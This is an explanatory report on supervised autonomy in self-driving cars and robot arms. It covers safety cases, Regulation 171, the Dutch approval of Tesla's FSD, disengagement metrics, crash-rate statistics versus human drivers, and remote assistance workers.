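Bainbridge distinguishes processes that people can simply shut down from those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is easy and cheap. If a fault develops within seconds, she says, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built.

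Many robot arms belong to the easy case. A supervisor who sees the gripper heading for the wrong cup can stop it, then take time to work out what went wrong. Stopping needs no steering skill, and a needless stop wastes only a few seconds. By the earlier formula, if a broken cup is ten times as bad as a needless stop, it is worth stopping the arm once the chance of breakage exceeds about 9 per cent. Stopping is riskier with some robots. An arm may be holding something heavy above a person, and a humanoid may fall over if its motors switch off.

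A moving car has no equivalent of the stop button. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, takes five seconds to stop a car travelling at 30 metres per second, and the car needs steering throughout. Stopping in a traffic lane can also cause a crash. Switching the system off is worse if the driver is not ready to take over or does not realise that it is off. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver seemed to have turned off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Of these crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds later.

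Robot supervisors can also get a better view of what the machine is about to do, for example through PHIL's headset. Tesla shows the car's planned path as a blue line on the touchscreen, but a driver has to look away from the road to check it.

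## What must a safety case for supervised autonomy show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For supervised autonomy, Nebot and Berrio Perez count driver monitoring, the interface and the way people intervene as parts of that system. A driving policy that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous even when the driver watches the road, for instance if its few mistakes happen too suddenly for anyone to correct.

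The safety case also needs a baseline. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The result depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that Tesla's claim of seven times fewer collisions with FSD rests on a comparison with the average US car, which is often old and lacks modern safety technology. When the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, the factor falls to 1.7. That figure still doesn't adjust for who uses the system and on which roads.

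### Six linked claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Hazardous errors are rare enough in the permitted conditions | Error rates from closed-loop tests and supervised driving, by road type, weather and severity, and proof that the car stays within those conditions |
| People can see the errors in time | For each type of error, the time between the first visible sign and the last moment at which a correction would work |
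| The supervisor is attentive | Gaze and response data from ordinary drivers after months of use, as well as from testers |
| The response works | Trials with unexpected errors, judged by whether the car avoids harm |
| The design contains misuse | Deliberate attempts to fool the monitoring, records of misuse by customers, and tests of what the car does when the driver stops responding |
| Each retrained version keeps these properties | Repeat tests of everything the old version passed, a gradual release and new data on drivers |

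The first claim concerns how many errors there are to catch, and the next three concern how many of them the supervisor catches. Success on one claim cannot make up for failure on another, so even a perfectly attentive supervisor is no help if an error leaves only half a second to respond.

Regulation 171 shows why the second claim needs its own evidence. It normally limits the sideways acceleration of lane-keeping assistance in cars to 3 metres per second squared, and its rate of change to 5 metres per second cubed. A car on a straight road that wrongly steered as hard as these limits allow would be about 0.8 metres off course after one second and 4.4 metres after two, which is more than a lane's width. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to show that drivers can control the system's actions given their reaction times.

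### How a better machine can make a worse pair

A simple model connects the claims:

harm per mile = hazardous errors per mile × share that the supervisor misses

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk used this product in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They argue that the two terms are linked because people supervise less well as errors become rarer.

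The following numbers are illustrative. A car makes one hazardous error per 1,000 miles, and its supervisor catches 99.9 per cent of them:

1/1,000 × 0.001 = 1 harm per 1,000,000 miles.

The next version makes one error per 10,000 miles. The supervisor now has roughly one error a year to catch, trusts the car and catches 98 per cent:

1/10,000 × 0.02 = 1 harm per 500,000 miles.

The machine now makes a tenth as many errors, but it and its supervisor together cause twice as much harm. To break even, the supervisor would have had to catch 99 per cent of the errors. More generally, if errors become k times rarer, the pair gets safer only if the share of errors the supervisor misses grows by less than a factor of k.

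The catch rate can also fall while the supervisor stays just as alert. Suppose nine out of ten of the first car's errors are slow and obvious, and the supervisor catches them all. The rest are sudden, and the supervisor catches 99 per cent of them, which gives 99.9 per cent overall. Training then removes the obvious errors and leaves the sudden ones. The car now makes a tenth as many errors, one per 10,000 miles, but the supervisor catches only 99 per cent of them, so the harm stays at one per million miles. Training on interventions may well leave the errors that are harder to catch, because an error that nobody noticed produces no takeover to learn from.

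The model simplifies a great deal. It counts every missed error as one harm, although many come to nothing and a few kill. It also ignores other road users, who often get out of the way, and supervisors who cause a crash by taking over needlessly. A fuller version would be

harm per mile = Σᵢ eᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) × sᵢ + t,

where eᵢ is the rate of errors of type i, cᵢ is the share the supervisor catches, sᵢ is the average harm from a missed one and t is the harm that takeovers themselves cause. The catch rates are the hardest to measure. A company's logs contain takeovers and crashes, but an error that the driver missed and that happened to do no harm may leave no trace.

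### What the standards require

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020. It requires developers to write a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and to have an independent assessor check it. It lists many hazards to consider but sets no pass mark for driving and no maximum risk. Developers must choose indicators that would reveal a false claim before anyone gets hurt. For example, a developer who relies on drivers rarely looking away for more than three seconds must measure how often they do. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not formally apply to a Level 2 car, but its method suits one well.

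ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers driver assistance. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a policy turning the vehicle across the path of an oncoming car even though the vehicle's cameras and computer are working. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think few remain.

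Regulation 171 is law in the countries that apply it, and some of its requirements address failures seen in earlier crashes. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system must not switch it off, as Uber's system did in Tempe. When the driver switches the assistance system off, the car must not automatically fall back to cruise control, which happened before many of the Autopilot crashes. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift five kilograms.

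The rules on attention allow long delays. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, escalate the warning within three more seconds, and begin to stop at most ten seconds after that. At 30 metres per second, a car that waited as long as the rules allow would travel 150 metres before the first warning and 540 metres before it began to stop. The operator in Tempe looked down six seconds before the impact, so such a system would have given a warning with one second left. Manufacturers may warn earlier, and they must also deal with drivers who repeatedly glance away.

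To get approval, the manufacturer submits a "safety concept", which describes how the design keeps the system safe with and without faults, including under foreseeable misuse. The authority audits this document and the company's safety management, and tests the car on tracks and public roads. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a newer regulation on automated driving, No. 185, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A report on the draft described it as relying more on a safety case, along with safety management and monitoring in service.

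Regulation 171 sets neither a maximum error rate nor a minimum catch rate. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better, and that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind wanders. Yet where a car may not fully comply with local traffic rules, the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". A safety case would need evidence for that assumption, which the required yearly reports would not supply. They include crashes, distance driven and the number of times the car stopped for an unresponsive driver, but not takeovers. Nebot and Berrio Perez recommend that safety evidence should also cover near misses, harsh braking and late manoeuvres.

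### Where regulators have approved it

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and remain responsible. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval combines Regulation 171 with exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows new technology that existing rules do not permit, provided it is at least as safe.

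RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. RDW compared the test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD, a much fairer baseline than the average US car, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics. But it has not published the results, citing commercial secrecy, so outsiders cannot judge whether the drivers and roads were comparable. In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance because it monitors the driver strictly, but by June it claimed only that the system was at least as safe.

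The test distance, 1.8 million kilometres, is also small. Tesla reports about one major collision per 5.1 million miles for FSD, and at that rate about 0.2 major collisions would be expected over the test distance. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", although RDW did not explain which incidents count as relevant. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should reveal problems sooner.

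In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected that the approved functions seem to exceed even the planned revision of the regulation. The original regulation left to later versions the rules for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts itself. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes a revision that allows such manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on the wheel elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when a UN working party adopted the draft, Norway's representative worried that it brought driver assistance too close to automated driving.

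Twelve European countries now allow the system, most recently Italy (Cook, *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The committee may vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). *Tesla's Christmas wish* (TechCentral.ie) reports that if the vote fails, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

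Much of the dispute has been about speeding and the product's name. Sweden's transport administration opposed approval while drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. RDW has since approved a cap of 10 per cent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The original text of Regulation 171 does not let drivers set any default margin above the limit. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany supports EU approval, and *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) describes the minister's position. France began its own tests with two cars in September, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*.

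In the United States, no authority approves driver assistance before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate and seek recalls afterwards. American customers already subscribe to FSD, and Tesla faces lawsuits and federal investigations there, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. RDW stresses that the European and American versions are not comparable, so a good record on one continent is weak evidence for the other.

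Carmakers in China already sell cars with supervised end-to-end driving, and Ren and colleagues collected takeovers from these production cars. The industry ministry must approve each model before it goes on sale. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a car with driver assistance, the ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what these systems can do and to control software updates more strictly. That September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for such systems, which it planned to apply to new models from 2027.

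### Why retraining makes evidence expire

Test results for an end-to-end policy apply only to the weights that were tested. When engineers fix a fault in hand-written braking rules, they can often show that the steering rules have not changed. In a single network, the same weights affect both braking and steering, so training on a few hundred late-braking cases may change how the car takes a roundabout. Such side effects can be large, as Li and colleagues found when updated planners failed in new ways.

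A software update can also make evidence about the driver out of date. After months with one version, a driver may have learned that it hesitates at a particular junction and be ready to intervene there. Suppose an update fixes that problem but misjudges a merge that the old version handled well. The driver still watches for trouble at the junction and trusts the new version at the merge because the old one was reliable there. New drivers would not show this effect, so the company has to test people who have used the previous version.

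Training a policy on a recorded takeover also makes that takeover less useful as a test, because good behaviour in a replay may mean only that the policy has memorised it. Engineers need to reserve some takeovers for testing, and ideally whole places and types of event.

Crash tests, brake tests and much of the data on the monitoring camera remain valid for a new version if the parts they cover have not changed. For the rest of the evidence, the developer can run the new version on all the old scenarios and release it to a few trained drivers first. The old version's record is still a reason for optimism, but the developer must argue that it applies to the new version.

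Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must report every change that affects the approved vehicle type. The authority then decides whether to extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. It can accept a change without new tests if the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm, contrary to TechCentral.ie's claim that European authorities test every update before release. It is difficult to know beforehand whether a retrained network meets that condition.

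Repeating a test once may not be enough either. For *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist System Alerting* (2021), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, and Benjamin Bauchwitz drove three Tesla Model 3s through the same situations. The warnings and driving varied considerably between the cars and between runs of the same car. A system that fails one time in ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test, but only a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row. A proposed amendment to Regulation 171 would clarify how repeatable tests must be for algorithms that are not based on rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

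### Is supervised deployment worth the risk?

The simplest argument for supervised autonomy is that a supervisor catches some errors that would otherwise cause harm. Supervision also lets a company start with a few trained drivers on easy roads and expand as the results come in. A large fleet also encounters rare events that no test programme would find. In about two months, Dutch customers drove 13 times the distance covered by RDW's European test data. If the system and its supervisor together are already safer than a person driving alone, waiting for perfect evidence also leads to avoidable deaths.

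Koopman argues that people supervise less well as errors become rarer, which makes the supervisor a weaker backup than this suggests. He also argues that a company that relies on drivers to find faults in an immature system is in effect testing it, and should use trained test drivers with proper oversight. A defender could reply that customers' cars now monitor the driver's gaze, whereas Uber's car in Tempe did not use gaze monitoring to warn its operator. Cummings's results weaken that reply, because a warning system that performs inconsistently cannot be relied on to rescue an inattentive driver. The reply would be stronger if companies showed, for every version, that drivers' responses had not worsened. The value of data on rare events depends on how the company collects it. Recordings of people driving manually also contain rare events and don't require customers to supervise unfinished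 software, but they don't show the situations that the policy's own driving creates.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if the operator had little real control. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

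The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. The NTSB criticised the operator's inattention and Uber's safety management. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's argument allows that she was partly to blame, because it concerns how blame was shared between her and a company that had left her alone with a task people are known to do badly.

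Tesla tells customers that they are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, whether or not FSD is on. On the same page, it credits FSD with the lower collision rate, although the driver and the software achieved that rate together.

Supporters of driver responsibility reply that somebody must be responsible in the moment, and that people watch more carefully if they will be held liable. Liability may well discourage deliberate misuse, such as covering the camera, but it is less likely to help with fading vigilance, and it cannot make anyone react in half a second. It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what the safety case assumes. If a manufacturer assumes that ordinary drivers will catch a certain error in two seconds, it should have to show that they can, and bear the responsibility if they can't. A driver who fell asleep after fooling the camera would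 still bear much of the blame.

### The case for a robot at work

For a robot arm, much more of the argument can rest on parts that do not learn. A separate safety controller can limit the arm's speed and force, and sensors can stop it when somebody comes near. *ISO/TS 15066* (2016), a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, limits sustained force to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. If the arm cannot exceed these limits whatever the policy outputs, the safety case needs far less evidence about how often the policy errs or how closely somebody watches.

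In the fuller formula, the limits reduce sᵢ, the harm from each missed error. A ten-kilogram moving part at 0.25 metres per second has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. A two-tonne car at 30 metres per second has 900,000 joules, about three million times as much, and no force limit can make a collision at that speed gentle. The physical limits also stay the same when engineers retrain the policy, so the evidence for them remains valid for each new version.

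Cars have weaker counterparts, such as speed caps, limits on steering and automatic emergency braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an NVIDIA design that runs a conventional rule-based system alongside the end-to-end policy and switches to it when confidence drops. Engineers can inspect the rule-based system and need not retrain it. The safety case still needs evidence that the switch happens when it should, because the policy can be confident and wrong.

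Force limits do not cover every way a robot can cause harm. An arm can spill boiling water, drop a heavy part or hold a blade, and a humanoid can fall on someone. A limit that engineers chose for a rounded gripper may be useless once a retrained policy learns to pick up a knife, so the developer has to check new skills against the original assumptions even when the safety controller has not changed.

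## Do falling intervention counts show that a system can run alone?

Miles per intervention, the distance driven divided by the number of times a person stepped in, is a popular measure of how close a car is to driving without a supervisor. A rising figure is a good sign, but it depends on the supervisor, the route and the counting rules as well as the car. The measure also gives a needless takeover the same weight as one that prevents a fatal crash.

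### What moves the number besides skill

The number of interventions per mile is

e × c + f,

where e is the rate of hazardous errors, c is the share of them that the supervisor catches and f is the rate of needless takeovers. Suppose a car makes one hazardous error per 1,000 miles. A wary driver catches 95 per cent of these errors and also takes over needlessly once per 1,000 miles, which makes one intervention every 513 miles. A year later, the driver trusts the car, catches only 70 per cent of its errors and takes over needlessly once per 5,000 miles. The figure has risen to 1,111 miles per intervention, although the software is the same and six times as many errors go uncaught.

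Easier routes have a similar effect. If a policy needs help once per 1,000 miles on motorways and once per 100 miles in cities, it averages 182 miles per intervention when it drives half its distance on each. If the company increases the motorway share to nine-tenths of the distance, the average rises to 526.

Training can also distort the intervention count. When training rewards a policy for avoiding interventions, as RLIF does, the count is no longer an independent test of the policy. It may fall even though the policy still makes the errors that supervisors tend to miss.

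### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test autonomous cars on its public roads to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes the results. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers December 2024 to November 2025.

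Miles per disengagement can change greatly in a year. Waymo's figure rose from 13,219 in 2019 to 29,945 in 2020, and Cruise's rose from 12,221 to 28,520 (Claims Journal, 2020; Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). Nuro's fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The count alone can't show whether Nuro's software got worse or the company took it to harder streets.

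The California DMV's reports leave out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also exclude systems below Level 3, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), and cars that operate under a deployment permit. When a company moves its most reliable cars from testing to deployment, their miles therefore no longer count toward its average. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

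Sources disagree about what counts as a disengagement. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) counts every exit from automated mode, and describes California's definition as narrower, covering only certain safety-relevant cases. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's latest rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

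Schwall and colleagues found 27 Waymo disengagements in Arizona in 2019 that would have led to contact with something, and these were fewer than one in a thousand of the total. Waymo's cars must therefore have left automated mode more than 27,000 times in 6.1 million miles, or at least once every 226 miles on average. In California that year, Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles. Different roads may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of nearly 60.

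In April 2026, California adopted rules that drop the count, which the California DMV decided "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under these rules, a takeover counts only if a system failure prompted it, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other new measures, including immobilised cars, hard braking and miles travelled. Some provisions take effect later.

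The new measure avoids counting harmless takeovers, but it may miss the errors that matter most in an end-to-end policy. If the network steers towards a cyclist while the cameras and computer work as designed, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the takeover was a precaution. The data on hard braking may reveal some of these cases, but not those in which the driver steers away without braking hard.

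### What would have happened without the takeover?

A takeover cuts short the event that would have shown whether it was necessary. Waymo estimates the missing outcome by replaying the event in a simulator, as Schwall and colleagues describe:

1. The simulator starts Waymo's software with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. It compares the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, Waymo concludes that there would have been no contact.
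3. If they do overlap, a model of human behaviour predicts how the other person would have reacted, given a certain response time and ability to brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator takes over to keep up speed. The driver behind never brakes in the recording, so the cars collide in the first version of the replay, even though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

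Schwall and colleagues studied 6.1 million miles of supervised driving by Waymo's cars around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel. They replayed the takeovers to estimate what would have happened if the operators hadn't intervened. The cars were in 20 actual contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The replays produced 27 more, so there would have been more than twice as many contacts without the operators. Nearly all the events involved a mistake by another road user, and Waymo expected none of them to cause severe injury.

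Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, a rate of about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's safety website now lists rates of 1.32 for human drivers in Phoenix and 0.30 for its driverless cars there. The comparison is rough because the software and service area have changed a great deal since 2019, but it gives no sign that the simulations made the cars look safer than they were.

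The method can still mislead. Waymo's behaviour model gives one response to each situation, while real people vary. Suppose that in 100 takeovers the modelled driver brakes just in time, but one real driver in ten would have been looking away. The simulation would show no contacts, when about ten would have occurred. The results also depend on judgements about individual cases. In one replay, a car on the wrong side of the road hits Waymo's stopped car at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had been able to swerve, there might have been no collision.

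A replay covers only a few seconds, so it can miss an error that leads to trouble later. It also begins with a takeover, so it leaves out any error that the supervisor missed. For an end-to-end policy, the simulator has to generate new images once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, because the recorded ones no longer match its position. Ren and colleagues did this for their tests. Flaws in generated images may change how the policy drives.

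Waymo ran these simulations with the software version that had been driving at the time. A newer version would have done better partly because engineers had already used the same takeovers to improve it. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company rejects judging readiness by simulation or road driving alone.

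### How many miles without a crash are enough?

A company could also just count the miles its cars drive without a crash. If crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record over n miles would be less than 5 per cent.

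Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to deaths on US roads, which then numbered 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car must drive 3/(1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If one death occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale.

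The same rule applies to smaller claims. Before a company in California can apply to deploy light vehicles, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about a sixteenth of that rate. California also requires a safety case, so the test miles are not the only evidence.

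The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Suppose one software version drives 200 million miles without a death and its successor drives 75 million. Together they have driven 275 million miles, but the successor's miles alone only rule out rates above 4 deaths per 100 million miles. The company needs separate evidence that the update made nothing worse before it can count the earlier miles.

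The supervision also has to stay the same. By the harm formula for safety cases, supervised miles measure the errors that the supervisor misses. If a supervisor prevents 99 per cent of the deaths that the car would otherwise cause, 275 million supervised miles without a death are compatible with a rate of 109 deaths per 100 million miles for the car alone, a hundred times the human rate. In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek. That data may help train the system, but supervised miles alone can't show that it is safe without a driver.

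*Article 39*, a Tesla dossier supporting European approval, reports that Tesla's engineering cars drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision "due to" FSD. That record is consistent with a rate as high as one such collision per 264,000 miles. Tesla estimates that US drivers overall have one major collision per 660,000 miles, so the record is too short to show that FSD matches them. The cars also had engineers at the wheel.

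### Two comparisons with human drivers

Tesla and Waymo both have enough miles to estimate crash rates directly, but they measure different things:

| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Waymo's driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 1.9 billion miles in North America in 2025, where and when drivers chose to use it | 271.3 million miles to June 2026, mostly where passengers wanted to go |
| Roads | All types, 63 per cent highway | City streets, without freeways |
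| Main crash measures | Major collisions, mostly those that set off airbags | Injuries, serious injuries and airbags |
| Human benchmark | Manually driven Teslas and the US average | All drivers in the same areas |
| Supervision | A driver who must watch the road | Nobody at the wheel, but remote workers can assist |

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, eight times the distance it gives for the average US driver. Older cars in the US average and differing crash definitions weaken this comparison. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators object that Tesla compares its airbag crashes with national data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes milder crashes. Tesla says in its notes on method that the tow-away data are the closest match, but the senators point to a separate federal category for airbag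 crashes. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses an earlier version of Tesla's claims as "marketing puffery".

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features are a much better comparison. This comparison also separates road types, which matters because only 46 per cent of manual driving is on highways. If every car had 0.2 major crashes per million miles on highways and 0.6 elsewhere, FSD would seem 16 per cent safer overall just because people use it more on highways. Tesla's dossier reports 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD on main roads, 50 per cent fewer on busier town streets and 40 per cent fewer on minor local roads.

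With so many miles, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but drivers' choices about when to use FSD plausibly could. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If a driver switches FSD off before confusing roadworks, the hardest part of the trip counts as manual driving. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, while the US regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD causes a problem and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD.

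Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. The figures are therefore moderately good evidence that FSD with a driver does no worse than a driver alone in the same kind of car, but they don't show how the software would do by itself.

Waymo's figures do address that question. Compared with its human benchmark, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury, 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. It had three crashes of that last kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. These are the company's own calculations, but anyone can download the underlying data, and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that one of these papers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A second paper,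 covering 56.7 million miles, also found large reductions.

The benchmark covers the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes old cars and drunk drivers. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven cars and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven cars.

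Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to include the estimated 32 per cent of crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. The result for airbags is just as strong and needs no such correction. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, with 48 per cent fewer injury crashes, compared with 96 per cent fewer in collisions at junctions.

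This is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. The evidence does not cover freeways or snow. Waymo pools results from all its software versions, so the average could obscure a recent decline in safety. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths, even though its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

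### What an honest measure would report

A company that wants to remove the supervisor should report results separately for each software version and type of road, including the miles driven, an average, and an upper bound. It should also say who was supervising and count interventions by cause, using rules set in advance.

The company should also look for errors that led to no takeover, for example by having reviewers watch a random sample of ordinary driving. If the supervisor caught 18 hazardous errors in a stretch of driving and reviewers find two more that the supervisor missed, the catch rate is about 90 per cent. The company could then tell whether interventions fell because the car improved or because the supervisor became less attentive.

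The company should also report replays of takeovers, using more than one assumption about how other people react. Suppose one version drives 5 million supervised miles in cities like Waymo's. Actual crashes and replays together give two airbag crashes if other drivers react quickly and six if they react slowly. The upper bounds on the crash rate are then about 1.3 and 2.4 per million miles. Waymo puts the human rate in its cities at 1.61, so the car's upper bound is below the human rate only if other drivers react quickly.

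## How much human work stands behind systems described as autonomous?

Waymo's crash figures come from cars with nobody at the wheel, but people keep those cars in service. Some respond from an office when a car sends a request for guidance, while others clean the car, charge it or fetch it when it gets stuck. Before the cars carried any passengers, people also helped train the software by driving, labelling data and correcting the software's errors.

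| Worker | Task | Trains the system? | Keeps it running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Drives a car or guides a robot to record good behaviour | Yes | No |
| Annotator | Sorts takeovers or marks attempts as successes and failures | Yes | No |
| Safety driver | Watches from inside the vehicle and takes over | Yes, if the company trains on takeovers | Yes |
| Remote assistant | Answers the vehicle's questions or approves its plans | Sometimes | Yes |
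| Remote driver | Controls the vehicle's motion from a distance | Possible, if the company records the driving | Yes |
| Field crew | Cleans, charges, repairs and recovers vehicles | No | Yes |

The amount of human work that went into training a machine is weak evidence of whether it can run alone. One clothes-folding robot learned from about 1,500 hours of demonstrations before anyone corrected it. Recording them would take one person 375 working days at four usable hours a day. But if 1,000 robots each used the trained policy for 2,000 hours, the demonstrations would come to less than three seconds of human work per robot-hour. Remote help for 3 per cent of the time would come to 108 seconds per robot-hour, and the total hours of help would double whenever the fleet doubled.

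Motional, a robotaxi company, says in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that plans reviewed by its remote assistants can also become training data. When a car meets unusual traffic controls, it stops, sends an assistant its proposed plan and waits. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. When the assistant suggests an alternative, the log could hold both the car's plan and the assistant's for the same moment, which is the kind of pair that preference learning needs. Motional does not say which training method it uses.

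It says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that the cars have improved at passing obstacles, but it does not show that remote interactions have become less frequent overall. The share would also fall from 90 to 6 per cent if obstacles still caused 90 interactions but the total rose from 100 to 1,500.

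### What the companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run or test self-driving vehicles. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance. They do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

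In its letter, Waymo said that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. According to Waymo, nobody watches a particular car or group of cars. When a car sends a question, software assigns it to a free assistant, who then returns to the pool. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, but the car keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. If this account is right, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) is misleading when it describes the assistants as overseeing the fleet.

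In remote assistance, a distant worker gives advice or approves a choice while the vehicle drives itself, whereas in remote driving the worker controls the vehicle's motion. Tesla allows both in its Austin robotaxi service. Its remote staff can take control when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. In a letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it, but it also says in the same letter that remote control can start only when the car is stationary.

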